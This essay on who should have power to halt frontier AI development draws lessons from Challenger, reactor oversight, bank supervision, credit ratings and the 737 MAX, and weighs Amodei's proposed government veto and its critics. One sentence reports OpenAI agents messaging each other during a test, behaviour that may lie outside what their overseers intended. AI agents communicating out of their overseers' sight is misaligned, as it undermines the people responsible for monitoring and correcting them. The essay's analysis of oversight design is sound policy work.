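On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers disputed the evidence. One of Thiokol's managers then told the company's vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

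Romzek and Dubnick thought the official investigation concentrated too much on technical and managerial mistakes. In their reading, NASA was trying to satisfy legitimate demands from politicians, who wanted frequent, affordable flights, and from a growing bureaucracy, which wanted staff to follow its procedures. These political and bureaucratic pressures distracted the agency from the professional standards that had been its strength in the 1960s. The reforms after the accident continued this trend and, in Romzek and Dubnick's view, were as likely to worsen NASA's difficulties as to improve its performance.

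In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) argues that the engineers' own working culture was part of the problem. She used interviews and more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. The boosters often came back damaged. Each time, engineers and managers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then found a cause, fixed it and classed the risk as acceptable. The next flights would show no damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement. They knew that the boosters worked, but not why. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She also found that the managers whom investigators had accused of breaking NASA's rules had in fact followed them.

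Vaughan accepts that the pressure to launch mattered. She argues that it affected engineers as well as managers, because it shaped what seemed reasonable to them before they consciously weighed anything.

If Romzek and Dubnick are right, the remedy is to protect experts from schedules and budgets and then defer to them. But Vaughan's account suggests that even well-protected experts may approve a danger they have grown used to. Threats of punishment would not help much, because people who have come to see a risk as normal don't think they are doing anything wrong. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found only two in which people had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages.

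The argument on the night before the Challenger launch fits Romzek and Dubnick's account, because engineers objected and managers overruled them. But engineers had also recommended flying after earlier damage, and Vaughan's explanation of those years rests on far more evidence. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also supports her explanation, because foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

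A frontier developer therefore needs experts whom its managers cannot overrule, including some who had no part in accepting earlier warnings. In May 2026, one team at OpenAI noticed agents messaging each other, and the staff who saw the same thing in June advised that the test could continue.

### Six choices in designing an arrangement

Anyone who wants to connect experts to the power to act has to decide who appoints the experts, who pays them, and whether officials must publish and answer their advice. They also have to decide who can stop a release or a training run, what standard applies to that decision, and who hears an appeal.

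Experts who hope to be reappointed have a reason not to annoy whoever makes the decision. A regulator that chooses its own advisers may prefer people who already agree with it, though long fixed terms reduce this risk. Developers can pay for the work without gaining much influence if the law sets the amount and someone else decides who receives it.

An official who rejects secret advice doesn't have to explain why. If the advice is public and the official must reply in writing, a court or legislature can compare the two documents. Experts can publish their conclusion without details that would help someone build a weapon.

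Checks just before release miss any harm a model has already done inside the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), warned that there would be pressure to do them quickly. She preferred regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter.

The standard of proof determines how sure somebody has to be before stopping a model. Let *D* be the cost of delaying a safe model, *H* the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. A delay is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*). Suppose a needless delay costs $2 billion and a dangerous release costs $198 billion. The regulator should stop the model if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it is dangerous.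 A regulator that had to show the model was more likely dangerous than safe would treat the two mistakes as equally costly.

A legislature should set *D* and *H* in advance, because both depend partly on whose losses count. An evaluator who finds a problem the day before a launch is poorly placed to decide what a delay is worth.

An appeal protects a developer from a mistaken or spiteful order to stop, but the order achieves little if the developer can carry on until the appeal is over. One compromise is to keep the order in force for the few weeks a panel has to decide. Designers of appeals tend to think of the company, but people at risk may want to challenge an approval as much as a company wants to challenge a refusal.

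### Expert committees that advise a regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, with up to 15 part-time members. In 1956 an earlier version of the committee reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld the report and issued a construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee to review every power reactor application and making its reports public. The reactor near Detroit partially melted down in 1966, though it released no significant radiation outside the plant.

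The commission appoints the members for four-year terms and can reject their advice, but its staff normally respond to it in writing. People who live near a proposed plant can ask for a hearing and later go to a federal court. In 1986 the commission set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Engineers can compare a design with that goal, so they do not have to decide themselves how much danger residents should accept.

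A committee like this still depends on the goodwill of the government it advises. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. He could not abolish the committee himself, because Congress had written it into law.

The EU's AI Act created a Scientific Panel of experts chosen by the European Commission. They must be independent of AI developers, but they may hold strong views about AI policy. Uuk names Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the November open letter that urged the EU to use all its powers. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge.

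If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" stating the facts and its reasons. The office may then use its powers to investigate and restrict the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on the panel's behalf.

The American committee is in a stronger position in two ways. It examines every application for a power reactor, while the European panel has to suspect a problem before it can raise an alert. And the AI Act's article on alerts doesn't oblige the Commission to publish an alert or act on it, so an alert could disappear, as the 1956 report nearly did. The Commission could fix much of this without a new law by promising to publish each alert with a written reply, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details.

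### Inspectors inside the firm

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest ones. They read loan files, question staff and send their criticisms to the board. If the bank does nothing, the agency can issue a formal order, remove a director or, in the worst case, close the bank. Senior examiners who leave the agency must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. A bank can appeal to an ombudsman within the agency and challenge formal orders in court.

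The banks pay for this through compulsory fees. That works well unless a bank can take its fees to another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose among several regulators by changing their legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That agency got 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue from another lender, Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency.

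Examiners may also have ample powers and decide not to use them. Schwartz and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Managerial Values and Accountability Pressures* describes how Israel's leading banks spent 11 years pushing up the price of their own shares until the scheme collapsed in 1983. The supervisor of banks had about 140 staff and could restrict what a bank's directors and managers were allowed to do. At first the supervisor supported limited manipulation because it helped the banks raise capital. Officials later realised that it was dangerous, but by then so many people owned the shares that stopping it would have caused large losses and public anger.

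Supervisors have also hesitated more recently. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved criticisms from its examiners. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Credit Suisse, which collapsed the same year after the Swiss regulator had used many of its powers but not the strongest.

These cases suggest that access and legal authority are not enough. A rule could help by forcing the next step, for example by turning a warning into an order if the company hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days. The supervisor could still grant more time, but would have to sign the extension and explain it.

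A drawback of banking supervision is that examiners keep most of their findings secret, partly because news of a weak bank can cause a run on it. An AI supervisor could publish much more, because chatbot users have no deposits to withdraw.

### Licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

Governments could also license private companies to do the checking. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such a system for AI in 2019. They called it a regulatory market because the licensed companies would compete to sell oversight to developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that after the Hugging Face attack, the UN's scientific panel included the idea among its options.

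California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Illinois' SB 315 centres on requiring large frontier developers to be audited.

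Private verifiers could probably hire engineers faster than a government agency and pay them more. But if developers choose among them, a verifier that refuses certificates will lose customers. A similar arrangement worked badly for credit ratings in the United States. The government officially recognised a few rating agencies, and the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid them. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

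A legal shield makes the problem worse, because a lenient certificate would then protect a careless developer in court as well as reassure its customers. A compulsory audit covers developers that would never volunteer for one, but the conflict of interest remains if they can pick the auditor. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the experiment with factories in Gujarat, would remove much of that conflict.

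Since an auditor's bad report stops nothing by itself, the law should also name who receives it and how long they have to respond.

### Checking delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration delegated checks to manufacturers' employees long before the two 737 MAX crashes. In the older system, the agency chose these employees and they reported to it, but by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

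Boeing originally told the FAA that new flight-control software could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but many of the agency's engineers did not learn of the change. After the first crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months later.

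The FAA's experts therefore had an estimate of the danger, and the agency had the power to ground the fleet, but no standard required it to do so. Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who does such work at large manufacturers, and it can fine managers who interfere with them.

Frontier AI already works much like this, although no regulator chose to delegate the checking, since developers run most of their own safety tests.

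The table sets out how the arrangements compare. The last row describes Boeing before the 2020 law.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays | Is the advice public, and must anyone answer it? | Who can stop the activity | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US reactor committee** | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Public; staff normally reply | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Adequate protection of the public, with numerical goals | Commission hearings, then federal courts; neighbours can take part |
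| **EU Scientific Panel** | European Commission | No duty to publish an alert or act on it | European Commission | For an alert, a concrete risk at EU level | EU courts |
| **Bank examiners** | The agency appoints; banks pay compulsory fees | Mostly secret; the bank must answer | The agency | Safe and sound management | Ombudsman, then courts |
| **Licensed verifiers and auditors** | The state licenses; the developer usually chooses and pays | Depends on the law | Usually nobody, on the verifier's word alone | The state's or the verifier's | Depends on the law |
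| **Boeing's delegated checks** | Boeing | Mostly internal | Federal Aviation Administration | Federal safety rules for aircraft | Within the agency, then courts |

The nuclear model is the closest fit for judging claims about catastrophic risk, because experts give public advice to a body that can refuse a licence. But nuclear reviewers study designs that change slowly, while an AI model may change several times during a review. An AI regulator would therefore also need something like the constant presence that bank examiners have.

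### A stop that begins as a contract

In *Who Can Say No?* Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to start before legislators act. Each large developer would host an independent team with an employee's level of access and the authority to halt certain actions. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI don't have that authority. All the participating developers would contribute to a fund that pays the teams, and an independent body would run the fund.

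A team that found a problem would take it to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. The person who held the power to stop would not report to the chief executive. The power would cover a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
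- letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment.

They borrow their idea of independence from NASA, which has a separate team check software whose failure could kill astronauts. The team has its own managers and budget, because technical independence alone would not be enough.

Each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and a full review takes six months. After two years, the developer has built six models and a single review team has checked four. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat this gap as proof of danger, since the length of a review does not determine its quality. They want the developer to say in advance which findings it must resolve before it starts the next model.

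The plan would come in stages. A developer could begin on its own by publishing who can stop which activities. The contract would follow, but its provisions for stopping work would take effect only once enough developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. Legislation would come last.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that, even with a contract, a developer that would lose years of work if stopped could withdraw or move the work abroad. They also leave some of the hardest rules for the contract to settle, including what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. Without those rules, the team would have the authority to stop a training run but no agreed basis for doing so, and the developer would dispute every decision. Competitors that agree to delay their products may also face antitrust questions, which is another reason to want legislation sooner.

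The case for the proposal rests largely on analogies with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, but chosen examples cannot show how often such mechanisms work. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they develop tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Still, they set a good test for a stopping power, which is that somebody has used it or has tested it while outsiders watched. A developer could run such a test next month by having an outsider order a halt to a minor training run and timing how long staff take to comply.

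### Amodei's call for a government veto

Dario Amodei wants Congress to go straight to legislation. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that requiring developers to publish their safety practices was no longer enough. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

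Two of these would give the government a veto. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that under one, government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the other, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

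The threshold rule gives experts a clearer task than an "unacceptable risk" standard does. They would have to establish what the model can do and whether its safeguards are strong enough for those capabilities, and the law would already specify what happens next. But whoever writes the thresholds decides most cases in advance. If Congress adopted a developer's own thresholds, the developer would still be setting its own standard.

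The speed limit needs less judgement, because an inspector could check compliance from computer logs without deciding whether a model was dangerous. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. A review might not be finished in that time, so the agency's power to extend it matters as much as the number of days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its most advanced models, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

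*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, supports the principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. The blogger worries that a reluctant developer could satisfy the wording of the law with a report that told regulators little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. A licensing rule would address part of this objection, because a developer that submitted a thin report would not receive permission.

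The American government may use such a power even without a careful procedure. In June, after the government clashed with Anthropic over the Fable and Mythos models, Axios concluded that the government was now able and willing to stop a frontier model. A law requiring published reasons, a technical finding and a quick appeal would make it harder for a president to block a model for political ends.

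### Would mandatory testing entrench the leading developers?

Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). The most common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering". He later called the plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*). He argues that models would wait in line for tests, that approval of drugs and aircraft takes years, and that China would win as a result.

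Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the related argument that regulation only companies with large legal teams can follow would let the leading developers write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the academic Dave Karpf (2026) supports regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself. He pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone might therefore preserve its lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

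Fixed costs are a reasonable worry because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing costs $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02 per cent of it, while one with $20 million spends half. The new audit rules that Congress passed after Enron proved especially expensive for small listed companies, and in 2010 it exempted the smallest from one of the costliest requirements.

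Quartz (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which excludes most AI companies. But if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching that threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The cost will also fall as chips improve, so a regulator would have to revise the threshold regularly or base it on what a model can do instead of how much computation its training used.

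Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest proportionate rules and shared supervisory services, which would let small developers share a testing team instead of each paying for its own. They concede that this would narrow the gap but not close it, and insist that the developers under scrutiny must not write the rules.

The queue depends partly on staffing. If ten developers each release three frontier models a year and a test takes six weeks, one team can test between eight and nine models a year, so four teams could handle all thirty. Finding four competent teams would be difficult but not impossible. A slow regulator would still do harm, so the law should set a deadline for decisions and let the regulator extend it when the tests reveal a danger.

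Amodei's wider position is also some evidence against the charge that he only wants protection. A company seeking protection through regulation would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield compliant developers from lawsuits. But thezvi quotes Amodei as opposing broad preemption of state laws and any weakening of liability. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Acting first has also set his company back. Freedom Bunker reports that it delayed its next model, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

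His motives matter less than the details of the law. A test that protects people from a pandemic would be worth having even if it also helped Anthropic, but a threshold that burdened Anthropic's rivals without reducing the danger would not be. Congress could address much of the charge by having a public agency set the thresholds, with advice from experts who have no stake in a developer. Le Pogam's question about the officials also needs an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the supervisor's decisions recorded and reviewed, including decisions to do nothing.

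Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts doubt the proposals would stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would still require experts to judge which models it covered, and somebody with the power to act on their judgement.

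### Signs that an arrangement is failing

An outsider can notice some signs of failure without understanding the technology, such as an exception that becomes routine. In 1985, after serious damage to the seals in the boosters, NASA formally restricted shuttle launches until engineers had resolved the problem. It then waived the restriction for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. An AI developer would be doing the same if it moved a threshold whenever a model approached it, or repeated a temporary exemption in one risk report after another.

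Another is a decision published without the experts' advice, as happened with the reactor near Detroit. If the European Commission closed a case and would not say whether its Scientific Panel had raised an alert, outsiders should suspect that the experts had disagreed with the decision.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open criticisms, which is a reason for any supervisor to ask how long a company's oldest problem has gone unfixed. A long list may mean that the examiners are thorough, but if it keeps growing while the supervisor takes no stronger action, the company has learned it can wait.

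Officials may also start citing the losses a halt would cause as a reason not to order one. In Israel, a senior central bank official wrote that it was undesirable for the bank to take the blame for a collapse in share prices. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so an order to halt its next model could cause losses for many ordinary investors. The larger the potential losses, the more a regulator needs a rule it adopted before knowing which company would suffer.

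Companies that change supervisors after criticism deserve attention, because a supervisor may depend on fees from companies that can leave, as the regulator of Countrywide and Washington Mutual did. Verifiers that almost never refuse a certificate also deserve attention. Before 2008, investors could see how many mortgage securities were receiving triple-A ratings, but few asked whether so many could be that safe.

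The people who do the checking are often the first to know about a problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did checks on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress made this result public only after both 737 MAX crashes. A regulator that surveyed those employees itself, and promised them anonymity, could have learned of the pressure two years before the first crash.
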